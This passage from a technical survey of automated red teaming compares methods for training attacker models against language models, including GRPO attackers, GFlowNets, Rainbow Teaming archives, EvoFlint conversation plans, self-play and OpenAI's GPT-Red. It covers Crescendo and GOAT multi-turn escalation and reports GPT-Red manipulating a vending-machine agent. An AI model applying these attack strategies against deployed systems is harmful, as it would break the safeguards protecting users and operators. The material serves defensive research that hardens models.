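*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026) describes an NVIDIA attacker that also starts from generated material. An LLM expands each goal into specific examples and ways of disguising the request, and combining these gives 36,220 training prompts. A judge scores the replies against five yes-or-no questions written for the goal. Training with GRPO raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals it trained on, and from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar goals. A version trained against a different target reached 38% on unfamiliar goals.

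The detailed prompts seem to have had some of the effect of a diversity reward. In earlier experiments with one goal, a simple detector counted any code as malware, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script. The researchers saw little of this once they trained on many goals with separate questions for each. However, every attacker scored zero on some unfamiliar goals, because the generated expansion had changed the details and the attacks no longer targeted what the detector checked.

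The researchers then added an explicit diversity term, which rewarded attacks for being far from a set that the untrained model had written. With Qwen3-8B as both target and judge, and one pass through the training data, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on the training goals but more often on unfamiliar ones, and its successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. When they added the same term to their best configuration, with Gemma-3-12b as target and judge and three passes, training collapsed and the attacker almost stopped succeeding. Training also collapsed in some other settings. Each result comes from a single run.

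The paper doesn't explain the collapse, but the weights are a plausible cause. Its appendix gives both runs a reward of 0.2 for a successful attack (the main text gives 1.0 for the best configuration) and weights the diversity term equally. If 0.2 is right, an attacker could gain more by moving away from the reference attacks than by succeeding. The reference set is also fixed, so the diversity term doesn't penalize the attacker for repeating an approach that is far from all the reference attacks. When the researchers read the attacks, they could not see any new features, even in the run that went well.

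### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, has a different aim from the start. Instead of looking for the attacks with the highest reward, it learns to produce each attack *x* with probability

*p*(*x*) = *R*(*x*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. Take the two strategies from the previous section, which succeed 62% and 52% of the time. If those are the only options and success is the reward, *Z* = 1.14, and the shares are 0.62/1.14 and 0.52/1.14, or about 54% and 46%. The attacker's overall success rate is 57%, compared with 62% if it used only the better strategy. It gives up five points of success and keeps both.

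Real attackers choose among many texts rather than between two strategies, so a strategy's share is the sum of the shares of all the texts that use it. A strategy with a hundred workable wordings will get about ten times the share of an equally successful one with ten. Sampling in proportion to reward guarantees some variety, but the mix of strategies can still be quite lopsided.

Lee and colleagues, who first applied GFlowNets to red teaming, train the attacker by minimising

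(ln *Z* + ln *p*(*x*) − ln *R*(*x*))²

for each attack, with *Z* as a number the model estimates along the way. If the attacker uses the two strategies 90% and 10% of the time, this loss is 0.25 for the common one and 2.30 for the rare one. The updates make the common strategy rarer and the rare one commoner, with a stronger push on the rare one, until both losses reach zero at 54% and 46%. Because the formula works for attacks from any source, the attacker can also learn from stored attacks and from ones sampled at unusually high temperatures. A useful find therefore doesn't vanish from training just because the attacker would seldom write it again.

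In practice, Lee and colleagues don't use the plain success rate. Their reward is roughly

*R*(*x*) = *s*(*x*)^(1/*β*) · *π₀*(*x*)^(1/*γ*),

where *s* is the classifier's score, *π₀* is the probability of the text under the starting model, and *β* and *γ* set how much each one counts. The second factor keeps the text natural. When *γ* = 1, this is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty, with ln *s* as the reward, and Lee and colleagues note that for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a known form of entropy-seeking reinforcement learning. So the new objective does not escape the arithmetic of collapse. With *β* = 1, the two strategies keep their 54% and 46%. With *β* = 0.1, the shares are 85% and 15%, and with *β* = 0.01 the odds are more than 40 million to 1. Lee and colleagues tried values across this whole range and found that the GFlowNet alone gave up either variety or success.

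They solve this with a second stage. They collect every first-stage attack whose score and naturalness pass set thresholds, then train the original model to imitate the collection, giving each attack equal weight. The resulting model no longer samples attacks in proportion to reward. The GFlowNet serves mainly to build a varied collection, and an attack counts as successful if it passes the thresholds, much as in DiveR-CT. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second took two.

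Against Gemma-2b-it, the GFlowNet alone succeeded 12% of the time, and the two stages together succeeded 85% of the time. An attacker trained only to succeed reached 98% by writing almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on only one of ten other models and failed completely on the rest, while the two-stage attacks succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on all ten. Attacks developed against Llama-2-7b-chat worked 65% of the time on GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model.

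These attackers need examples to start from. Zhao and colleagues object that GFlowNet red teaming depends on about 3,000 hand-collected toxic prompts and has little incentive to look for kinds of attack missing from them. A small study by Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026), supports this concern. They found that the dataset was dominated by hate speech and full of near-duplicates, and they got better results after removing the duplicates and adding 600 manipulation attempts. Using the two-stage recipe against Gemma 3, they raised the success rate from 8% to 79%, but the average similarity between attacks fell only from 0.62 to 0.54. They consider that the high success rate makes up for this, which is hard to accept if the purpose is to find different failures.

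### Making GFlowNets more stable

The weak point of the GFlowNet loss is *Z*, since nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts. Suppose the attacker has reached the correct shares of 54% and 46%, but its estimate of *Z* is twice the true value. The loss is then the same for both strategies, (ln 2)² ≈ 0.48, and training pushes both of them down at once, although nothing was wrong with either. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by comparing attacks in pairs:

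[ln(*p*(*x*₁)/*p*(*x*₂)) − ln(*R*(*x*₁)/*R*(*x*₂))]².

*Z* cancels out, and the loss is zero when the two attacks' probabilities have the same ratio as their rewards.

Judges' scores are noisy, so Kwon and colleagues also ignore any pair whose log rewards differ by less than 0.5. The two strategies in the example differ by ln(0.62/0.52) ≈ 0.18, so training would never compare them directly. Their shares would depend on comparisons with much weaker attacks. Kwon and colleagues prove that the ideal result stays the same as long as the remaining comparisons link all the attacks. They also argue that finding many kinds of attack matters more here than exact proportions.

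Their last addition deals with gibberish, which toxicity classifiers often score at 0.2 or 0.3. They set the reward to zero if the starting model assigns the seven least likely tokens in an attack too low a probability on average. Without any such check, training with either the old loss or the new one produced no successful attacks.

The resulting system, Stable-GFlowNet, generated 1,024 attacks against a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. About 93% succeeded, and they fell into 134 groups by embedding similarity. The original GFlowNet had a similar success rate, but its attacks fell into only 18 groups, and those of an attacker trained on success alone fell into three. After safety training on the original GFlowNet's attacks, a target still failed against 23% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. A target trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks failed against only 0.03% of the original's.

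Simple changes account for much of the improvement. In Kwon and colleagues' ablations, the old loss yielded 14 groups when the reward included the starting model's probability, and 67 with the new gibberish filter. Comparing attacks in pairs raised this to 108, but simply replacing *Z* with the batch average gave 106. Ignoring noisy pairs brought the total to 121.

Counting groups also favours attackers with many successes. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that Kwon and colleagues did not retrain for this target, succeeded only 7% of the time, but its roughly 75 successes formed about 75 groups, so nearly every one was different. Stable-GFlowNet's 134 groups came from about 950 successes. Since none of these attackers had a fixed goal, many of the groups may differ in topic rather than strategy.

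The new system's results are not always stable. When Kwon and colleagues tried its attacks on Llama 3.2, which it had not trained against, the success rate averaged 15% with a standard deviation of 17 points.

### When each method is worth using

If a tester only needs to show that a target can fail, training on success alone is still the simplest choice, because one working attack is enough and seeking variety would only take more time.

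A novelty reward is easy to add to an existing training set-up and doesn't need a collection of starting attacks. It suits targets that fail often enough for the attacker to find successful attacks early in training. DiveR-CT's threshold is worth the extra work for a tester who will run the same attacker against several targets, because choosing a success level is easier than retuning weights for each target. With either method, the tester should rescore the attacks with a second classifier and read a sample to check for nonsense.

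Generated goals are best suited to evaluation, because an operator such as the bank wants a separate result for each of its rules. They are close to essential for prompt injection, where no general classifier can tell whether a reply is what the user asked for. Rewarding changes of style between attempts makes sense when each goal will get many attempts, as long as success on the stated goal doesn't fall as it did in the jailbreak test.

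GFlowNets are most attractive for producing training data, where a developer wants thousands of successful attacks and can run many queries against the target. When the target changes, a developer using Lee and colleagues' method doesn't have to repeat the long first stage. They can rescore the stored attacks against the new version and rerun the second stage, retraining the attacker on those that still work.

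There is little evidence for choosing among the three families, because nobody has compared them all on a recent large model. Kwon and colleagues come closest, but they left out Beutel and colleagues' method and trained against a very small target model. A developer would learn more from a short trial of two methods on the actual target than from the published rankings, if people counted the different strategies in an equal number of successful attacks from each method.

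## Storing strategies and training against several defenders

A developer can also keep attacks varied without rewarding the attacker for variety. One way is to store attacks in an archive sorted by type, so that a new attack competes only with others of its type. Another is to train the attacker against several defenders, since a strategy that beats one may fail against another.

### A grid where weak attacks can survive

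MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search algorithm from 2015, keeps its archive as a grid. The user chooses which features form the axes, and each cell holds the best solution found so far for one combination of those features. The search alters a solution from the grid, scores the result and matches it to a cell by its features. The new solution is stored if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the solution already there.

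*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this algorithm to attacks on language models. A small grid for the bank's assistant might have two goals and two strategies. Each number is the judge's score for the attack in that cell.

| | False claim of authority | Invented emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose a balance | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Make an unrequested payment | 0.7 | empty |

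Suppose the search starts from the 0.9 attack and aims for the empty cell. It rewrites the attack for the new goal, then for the new strategy, and the result scores 0.3. A search that kept only the three best attacks overall would discard this one, but the grid keeps it because its cell was empty. The search next writes a second false-authority attack on the balance, which scores 0.85. That is better than three of the four stored attacks, but the search discards it because the attack already in its cell scores 0.9.

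Later the search picks the 0.3 attack as its starting point and changes the goal back to disclosing a balance. The new attack scores 0.6 and replaces the 0.4 attack in the top right cell. The 0.3 attack was worth keeping because the search could reuse its emergency.

Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. The search first picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current attack is weak. At their setting, a cell with a score of 0.5 is about 55 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.9. An LLM called the mutator then rewrites an attack to fit that cell, once for each axis.

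A judge compares the target's replies to the new attack and to the one already in the cell, and the attack that drew the more harmful reply is kept. When Samvelyan and colleagues used a score from the classifier Llama Guard instead, the attacks soon reached the maximum score and the archive almost stopped changing. Those attacks scored higher than the judge's selections when evaluated with Llama Guard but lower when evaluated with GPT-4, which suggests that the search had found Llama Guard's errors.

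After 2,000 iterations with the comparing judge, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the 100 stored attacks successful against Llama 2-chat 7B. Two simpler versions did worse, one that wrote every attack from scratch and one that rewrote attacks only within their own cells. Attacks from one part of the grid therefore seem to be useful starting points for attacks in other parts.

### What a full grid can hide

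A hundred full cells can contain far fewer than a hundred different attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues discard a new attack if its BLEU overlap with its parent is too high, which removes about 24% of what the mutator writes. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search copied its best prompts into many cells. The filter compares each attack only with its parent, so two attacks with the same parent can still be close copies of each other.

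The labels are also unreliable. The search chooses a cell before the mutator writes the attack, and nothing checks that the attack fits, so a cell marked "role play" may hold an attack that uses no role play. Several of the ten styles, such as slang and misspellings, are differences in wording more than in strategy. A tester should therefore relabel the stored attacks before reporting how many strategies the archive contains.

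Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the axes are fixed too, so the search can't add a style that nobody listed, and that the method is less likely to find an attack for one specific request. They tested this with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, writing ten attacks for each. At least one attack succeeded on 41 of the requests according to Llama Guard, but on only seven according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR, the simpler method that revises one prompt repeatedly, succeeded on 11 according to Llama Guard and one according to the benchmark's classifier, using the same mutator and twice as many attacks. The archive did better by either classifier, but its measured success depends heavily on which one is used.

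### Storing plans for whole conversations

*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) extends the archive to multi-turn attacks. Each entry is a plan divided into phases, each with an objective and a turn limit. A plan against the bank's assistant might spend two turns on ordinary account questions, two on establishing that the writer is a relative, and the rest on asking for the balance. An attacker model improvises the messages. The plan leaves details such as the persona and topic open, so the attacker can reuse it for other goals in the same risk category.

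An LLM creates new plans in four ways. It repairs an old plan after reading the full transcript of a failed conversation (35% of new plans), varies an old plan freely without seeing how it performed (35%), combines phases from two plans (20%), or writes one from scratch (10%). Without the plans written from scratch, the search would be limited to variations on its starting plans.

EvoFlint scores each plan on its success rate over three trial conversations and on its peak severity, which is the highest score, from 0 to 1, that the judge gives any single reply in those conversations. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one.

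| Plan | What happens in three trials | Success rate | Peak severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One serious violation, two refusals | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| B | A mild violation every time | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | Partial compliance but no violation | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | A refusal at every turn | 0 | 0 |

In this example, neither A nor B dominates the other, so both can survive. C is worse than either, but it dominates D. A search based on success rate alone would treat C and D as equal failures, although C made partial progress and may need only a better final phase.

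However, judge errors can distort the peak score. In three conversations of ten turns, the judge scores 30 replies, and one badly inflated score sets the peak for the whole plan. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of receiving such a score, a worthless plan would have a 45% chance of getting at least one.

The archive has six cells, one for each risk category, each holding up to 15 plans. Qiao and colleagues don't divide the cells further by style, because they think conversation styles don't fit a fixed list. Within each cell they use an older method, novelty search with local competition. A plan's novelty is its average embedding distance from its nearest neighbours, and its local rank is how it compares with those neighbours on the two scores. A new plan is added unless a stored one beats it on both novelty and local rank. A mediocre plan can therefore stay if it is far from all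 the others, while a near copy of a good plan has to compete with the plans it resembles.

These distances compare LLM-written descriptions of the plans, so a plan with a new setting can look novel even if the conversation works the same way as before. After five generations against GPT-4o, the archive held 39 plans, with four to ten in each category. Qiao and colleagues cite this count and some examples as evidence of the archive's variety, but give no separate diversity score. Most of the examples place the request in a professional or fictional setting, so a coarse list of strategies could group them under those two headings.

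The plans also share a memory. After each generation, an LLM reads the conversations and records up to three lessons about the target, such as which kinds of framing it usually refuses. These lessons inform later plans, and a lesson carries more weight if the population does better in the next generation. This is a rough test, because the population may have improved for other reasons. Sharing lessons avoids rediscovering the same facts in each line of plans, but it could also push all the lines towards the same approach. Qiao and colleagues report no run without the memory, so its effect on variety is unknown.

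### A map of failures by risk category

Sorting the archive by risk category makes it easy to see where a target is weak. Qiao and colleagues ran EvoFlint on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard public set of harmful requests, and it succeeded on more of them than any of the six earlier attackers they tried.

| Target | All requests | Cybercrime | Illegal activity | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
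| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60% | 88% | 36% | 47% |

The developer of Claude Sonnet 4.6 could learn little from its overall rate about where to improve the model. The breakdown would let the developer identify cybercrime as an area to work on, since the two models are about equally weak there despite the large difference in their overall rates.

The 0% result needs more caution because it shows only that EvoFlint found no working attack within five generations. Qiao and colleagues say that more generations or different starting plans would be a natural next step. Each category has only about 26 requests on average, and a single GPT-4o judge scored everything. A developer could reasonably start with the 91% result and search again with another method where EvoFlint scored 0%.

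### Strategies that survive a defence

*Auto-RT* also separates the strategy from the prompt, but it trains a model to write strategies instead of keeping an archive of them. One model writes a general strategy without seeing any goal, and a second model applies it to particular harmful requests. Only the first is trained. If a strategy is too similar to earlier ones, or the rewritten request no longer matches the original, the system penalizes the attacker without querying the target. The 2026 conference version of *Auto-RT* calls this dynamic strategy pruning.

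Its other technique addresses how rarely attacks succeed against a well-defended target. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the target to be less safe and send every attack to both models. An attack earns 0 if the weakened copy resists, 1 if only the weakened copy fails, and 2 if both fail, so the attacker gets some credit for attacks that come close. But if the copy is too weak, its failures are a poor guide to the real target, so the researchers weaken it in stages and stop before its failures become erratic.

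The second round of attacks, made after the target has learned to resist the first, shows what each technique contributes. These are the results for Vicuna 7B.

| Training | Success, first round | Success, second round | Similarity between strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 32% | 20% | 0.64 |
| With early stopping | 37% | 43% | 0.57 |
| With the weakened copy | 41% | 47% | 0.66 |
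| With both | 56% | 47% | 0.57 |

The weakened copy helped the second round as much as both devices together, even though the strategies' embeddings were slightly more similar. This suggests that an attacker may run out of working strategies partly because it gets too little feedback on its failures, which a reward for novelty would not fix.

### One model on both sides

In self-play, the defender changes throughout training rather than once, as in that test. Suppose again that one strategy works 62% of the time and another 52%. If the defender trains on the first until it works only 40% of the time, the attacker has a reason to switch to the second, though it could still rely on one strategy at a time. In Tava's experiments, updating the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it.

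*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model learns to be both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. Each role writes out reasoning that the other doesn't see. A judge then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

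The defender is rewarded for giving harmless replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward for each exchange is the opposite of the defender's. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also gets a bonus for preserving the intent of the original request, which helps keep its attacks relevant.

To support the method, the researchers prove that the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing its policy alone. The proof is by contradiction. If one prompt still drew an unsafe reply, scored −1, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average to −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0, so the original defender could improve by switching to that policy, and the state would not be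 an equilibrium.

The theorem describes an ideal end point but doesn't show that training reaches it. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, and the theorem doesn't cover how varied the attacks will be.

In experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic out of 35 for 86% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used no tactic for more than 30% of its attacks, which were about 18% more varied by embedding distance. The fixed-defender attacker also strayed more often from the intent of the original requests. However, when the researchers removed the private reasoning, the self-play attacks became the least varied of all, so a changing opponent was evidently not enough by itself to produce variety.

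The defender also improved. After training with some ordinary conversation mixed in, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters failed on 37% of a set of disguised harmful requests, down from 74%. It remained weak against multi-turn attacks. X-Teaming, which automates such attacks, broke the original model on 38 of 50 requests and the trained model on 33.

### Training GPT-Red against many defenders

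OpenAI's GPT-Red trains against several defenders. As Wallace and colleagues describe it, each round begins with a task for a defender, such as answering a question from web search results. The system chooses one of the defenders, a goal for the attacker, and a place where the attacker may insert text. The attacker can test drafts on that defender, read its responses, and revise. When the attacker submits its final version, the system checks that it is valid and lets the defender continue the task. The attacker earns reward if the attack achieves its goal, the defender earns reward if it resists and still completes the task, and both then update.

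Training against several defenders can preserve variety in an attacker's strategies, but only to the extent that the defenders' weaknesses differ. Suppose strategy A works 80% of the time on one defender and 20% on another, and strategy B does the reverse. An attacker that used only A or only B would succeed half the time on average. One that can test its drafts first will learn to use A on the first defender and B on the second, and succeed 80% of the time. It keeps both strategies even without a reward for variety. But if a strategy C works 85% of the time on both defenders, the attacker has no further use for A or B.

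Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single defender often collapsed to a narrow class of strategies. They then added more defenders, which they chose to be robust to different kinds of attack. In one early run, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tested the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Successful attacks did not always transfer, so they concluded that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

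An attack's failure to transfer to a second model is weak evidence that it uses a different strategy from other attacks. The GCG strings that broke Vicuna all came from one search method, yet none of them broke GPT-4. An attack can use the same strategy as others and still depend on the quirks of one model. Transfer also depends on how well the second model resists attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues found that attacks developed on Mistral 7B worked 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B, while attacks developed on Llama 2-chat 7B worked 64% of the time on Mistral 7B.

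The other evidence for GPT-Red's variety is mostly informal. Wallace and colleagues say that its attempts differ strongly even within one training environment, but they judged this by reading the attempts and report no count of strategies or diversity score. They also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to collapse, though they don't publish the figures.

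Some details suggest that collapse remained a problem. Other runs specialised too, besides the one that focused on ambiguous rules, and OpenAI drew several of its evaluation sets from such specialised attackers. GPT-Red often uses text that imitates the defender's reasoning, and Wallace and colleagues say this works reliably on a wide range of models, much like strategy C. Developers who want varied attacks may therefore still need to combine several runs.

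There is better evidence that the attacker kept its earlier skills. In a smaller self-play experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both sides during training and tested them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones, including against old versions of the defender. If the two sides had been cycling through the same strategies, later attackers should have lost some of their ability to beat old defenders.

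### GPT-5.6 after training on the attacks

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, and the model became much harder to attack. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks on it succeeded in scenarios from the prompt-injection contest. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for that contest, which matters because those attacks did not come from GPT-Red.

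GPT-5.6 had more room for improvement on the hardest tests. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded whole datasets and all agent coding tasks from training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89% at best. Some of the failures may be grading errors.

Nearly all these results concern prompt injection, so they provide little evidence about whether the same training would protect a model against a user who leads it towards harmful content over a long conversation.

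### Cost and reuse

The costs that researchers report are hard to compare directly, but they differ in kind as well as in size.

| System | Reported or implied cost | What a tester can reuse | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 14,000 batches of model calls, about two days on a GPU cluster | The stored prompts | Every prompt and its label |
| EvoFlint | Up to 13,500 replies from the target | Plans that fit new goals | Every plan and its ancestry |
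| Self-RedTeam | Two to four hours on four H200 GPUs | A trained model | Samples of its attacks |
| GPT-Red | About as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model | An attacker that adapts to new targets | Samples of its attacks |

EvoFlint's figure is based on 15 new plans in each of six categories for five generations, with three conversations of up to ten turns per plan. It excludes calls to the attacker and the judge. With batches of 16 to 32 prompts, Rainbow Teaming would have sent its target 32,000 to 64,000 prompts to fill 100 cells, which is expensive for a tester who pays per query. Self-RedTeam seems to need little compute partly because its models have only 3 to 14 billion parameters. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone, before any other training was added.

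An archive is the easier thing to reuse when a target changes slightly. The bank could rerun the stored attacks after each update to its assistant and see at once which weaknesses had returned. The prompts may not help much against a very different target. About half of Rainbow Teaming's attacks worked on a model other than the one they were found on, and those found on well-defended models transferred best, so it is better to build the archive against the hardest target available. EvoFlint's plans should stay useful for longer, because the attacker writes new messages for each conversation.

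A trained attacker takes more resources at the start but can find a new approach when an old one fails. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then got the real agent to mark down an expensive item, order a new one to sell at a loss, and cancel another customer's order. An archive of old prompts probably could not have done this without a model to adapt them.

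An archive is more useful than a trained attacker to a safety team that has to explain its findings. A reviewer can read all 39 plans, merge those that are really the same and notice which approaches are missing. With a trained attacker, the reviewer sees only the attacks it happens to produce and can't see strategies it has stopped using. Developers can combine the two methods by storing a trained attacker's successes in an archive during training. Qiao and colleagues propose the reverse combination, training a defender against a growing archive, but have not yet tried it.

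### Whether variety made the defenders stronger

None of the experiments in this section shows that variety itself helps a defender. To show this, a developer would train two copies of one model on the same number of equally successful attacks, one set narrow and the other varied, and then test both copies against new attackers.

GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in far more than its exposure to GPT-Red, and OpenAI reports no version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. In a more controlled experiment on a smaller model, Wallace and colleagues compared defenders trained against three attackers: a prompted model, a prompted model that could test its drafts, and a self-play attacker. The self-play attacker produced the most robust defender, but it was stronger than the other two and also kept improving as the defender did. Either advantage could explain the result.

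Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on safe replies to 1,200 attacks from 12 archives. This cut the success rate of attacks in three other archives from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the trained model, however, it reached a 39% success rate. That figure is the better guide to how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. It is still a large improvement, but they did not compare it with training on a narrow set of attacks. They could have used the archives built without the similarity filter, whose attacks were at least as successful and much more alike.

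The Self-RedTeam experiments come closer to testing whether varied attacks help, but they give little evidence that variety matters. They compared self-play with training a defender on the original requests, with no attacker to disguise them. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-play did better on all four sets of disguised harmful requests. That could mean that varied attacks help, or only that a model has to see some disguised requests to learn to resist them.

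| Failures on disguised requests | Requests as written | Self-play | Self-play without private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 9.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 51.4% | 27.2% | 30.8% |
| DAN | 12.2% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| HarmBench | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

The last column casts doubt on the claim that more varied attacks produced better defenders. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet its defender did better than the ordinary self-play defender on two of the four sets. The two defenders answered similar shares of harmless requests written to look suspicious (94.8% and 95.5%), so the improvement did not come from refusing more. This comparison is fair only for Qwen, because on Llama models the version without reasoning refused far too much. Even for Qwen the test is imperfect, because removing the reasoning also changes how the defender works.

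The best evidence for variety comes from the two GFlowNet attackers in the previous section, which had similar success rates. Training a target on the more varied attacks protected it against the less varied ones much better than the reverse. Each target faced only the other attacker's existing prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well either would resist a new search for attacks.

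## Moving from single prompts to conversations

Most of the training experiments so far used attacks of a single message. In a conversation the attacker has to choose a series of messages, and each reply changes what it can usefully send next. Researchers treat this as a sequence of decisions. The *state* after turn *t* is the attack goal *g* together with everything both sides have written,

*sₜ* = (*g*, *x₁*, *y₁*, …, *xₜ*, *yₜ*),

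where the *x*'s are the attacker's messages and the *y*'s the target's replies. The *action* is the next message, which the attacker draws from its policy *π*(*xₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*). The target sees the messages but not the goal. The conversation ends when the judge records a failure or the turns run out, and the reward is usually a single 1 or 0 for the whole conversation.

Suppose an attacker has five turns to get another customer's balance from a bank's assistant. After two turns of small talk, the state consists of the goal and those two exchanges. The attacker has received no reward yet and has no direct evidence that the small talk helped, but it must decide whether to claim authority now or wait.

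### Credit, chance and the cost of searching

Because the reward arrives at the end of the conversation, it is hard to tell which turn earned it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Standard group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gives every message in a conversation the same advantage. If the fraudster's fourth message got the balance and the second was pointless, training reinforces both equally. These errors average out over many conversations, but more slowly as conversations get longer.

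The target's replies also vary from one run to the next. If each of five messages has a 90% chance of drawing the reply the attack needs, the whole sequence works only 59% of the time, so a good sequence may well fail if the attacker tries it only once. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by starting several conversations for each goal and reporting ASR@*k*, the share of goals on which at least one of *k* conversations succeeds. Other researchers set the target's randomness to zero, which makes results easier to repeat but less like those from a deployed chatbot that runs with some randomness.

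The third difficulty is the number of possible conversations. Four candidate messages per turn give 4⁵ = 1,024 five-turn conversations, and a search has to call the target at every branch.

| Calls to the target | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every branch | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,364 |
| Keep the best 4 after each turn | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 68 |
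| Keep up to 32 at random | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 128 | 340 |

Keeping only the best four branches cuts computation by 95%, but it leaves 16 finished conversations instead of 1,024, and those 16 share many of their earlier messages. Even if the search chose which four branches to keep at random, the conversations at turn five would on average come from only about two of the four opening messages. In 18% of searches, they would all come from one.

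Picking the best branches usually narrows the search faster, because the branches from one slightly higher-scoring opening can take all four places. It also tends to drop attacks that build slowly. A fraudster who spends two turns on ordinary account questions scores nothing at turn two, while one who asks outright and gets a vague, partly helpful answer scores something. The search drops the first conversation, even though it might have succeeded at turn five.

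A tester can avoid much of this, still with 68 calls, by keeping the best branch from each of the four openings. This works like a small archive with one cell per opening, but the tester can no longer keep two branches from a promising opening.

### Crescendo and its fixed pattern

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, avoid the search by fixing the general pattern of the conversation in advance. In their attack, Crescendo, the attacker starts with a general question related to the goal and asks for a little more each turn, building on what the target has just written. The railway chatbot example follows this pattern, with questions about the hotel, then the walk, then a daily walk.

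*PsychoPass* (2026) describes a common implementation in which a judge scores, after each reply, how fully the target has met the goal on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds when the score reaches 0.8 and fails after eight turns. If the target refuses, the attacker deletes the refused exchange from the conversation and tries a different message, at most twice per attack.

Deleting a refusal from a conversation requires access that not every user has. Some chat services let people edit an earlier message. When a service didn't, Russinovich and colleagues started a new chat in their manual tests. If customers can't edit their messages to the bank's assistant, a test that deletes refusals will overstate what they could do.

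Crescendo's early messages are harmless, so its relevance depends on the final output. Russinovich and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare that output with the original task. They used a second GPT-4 judge to review the first judge's reasoning, because the first sometimes did not record a success even when its reasoning said that the target had completed the task.

A fixed pattern should limit variety, and the first comparison supported this. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) ran each attacker three times per goal and measured the average embedding distance between the results. Crescendo scored 0.22 to 0.25, depending on the target, and their own attacker scored 0.32 to 0.36. They attribute Crescendo's lower scores to its fixed strategy and human-written examples. Song and colleagues later found the reverse on the same benchmark when they compared attacks on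 the same goal turn by turn. With the goal removed from the embeddings, Crescendo scored 0.29 and Ren and colleagues' attacker scored 0.16. The measures and set-ups differ in several ways, so it is unsettled which attacker produces more varied attacks.

### Planning the conversation

GOAT, the attacker that Pavlova and colleagues built at Meta, chooses a strategy at every turn. Its instructions describe seven techniques, such as fictional scenarios and role play. Before each message, it writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about its progress towards the goal, and a strategy, which may combine several techniques. No judge guides it during the conversation, but one compares each reply with the original request afterwards.

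GOAT succeeded on 97% of 100 harmful goals against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo, with ten conversations per goal and five turns per conversation. It beat Crescendo on every target. Pavlova and colleagues gave both attacks the same attacker model and the same five-turn limit, but this limit suits GOAT better because Crescendo needs more turns to escalate. But in Song and colleagues' tests against Llama 3.1 8B, Crescendo succeeded on 34% of first attempts and GOAT on 4%. The attacker model may explain some of this reversal. Pavlova and colleagues used a model trained to help regardless of safety, and they say GOAT's success depends largely on how willing and capable its attacker model is.

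Pavlova and colleagues measured variety by counting the techniques in successful conversations against Llama 3.1 8B. GOAT overwhelmingly opened with a hypothetical scenario but used its techniques more evenly by the last turn. An average over all turns would hide this narrow start. Because the count covers only successes, a technique could be common because GOAT used it often or because it worked well on that target.

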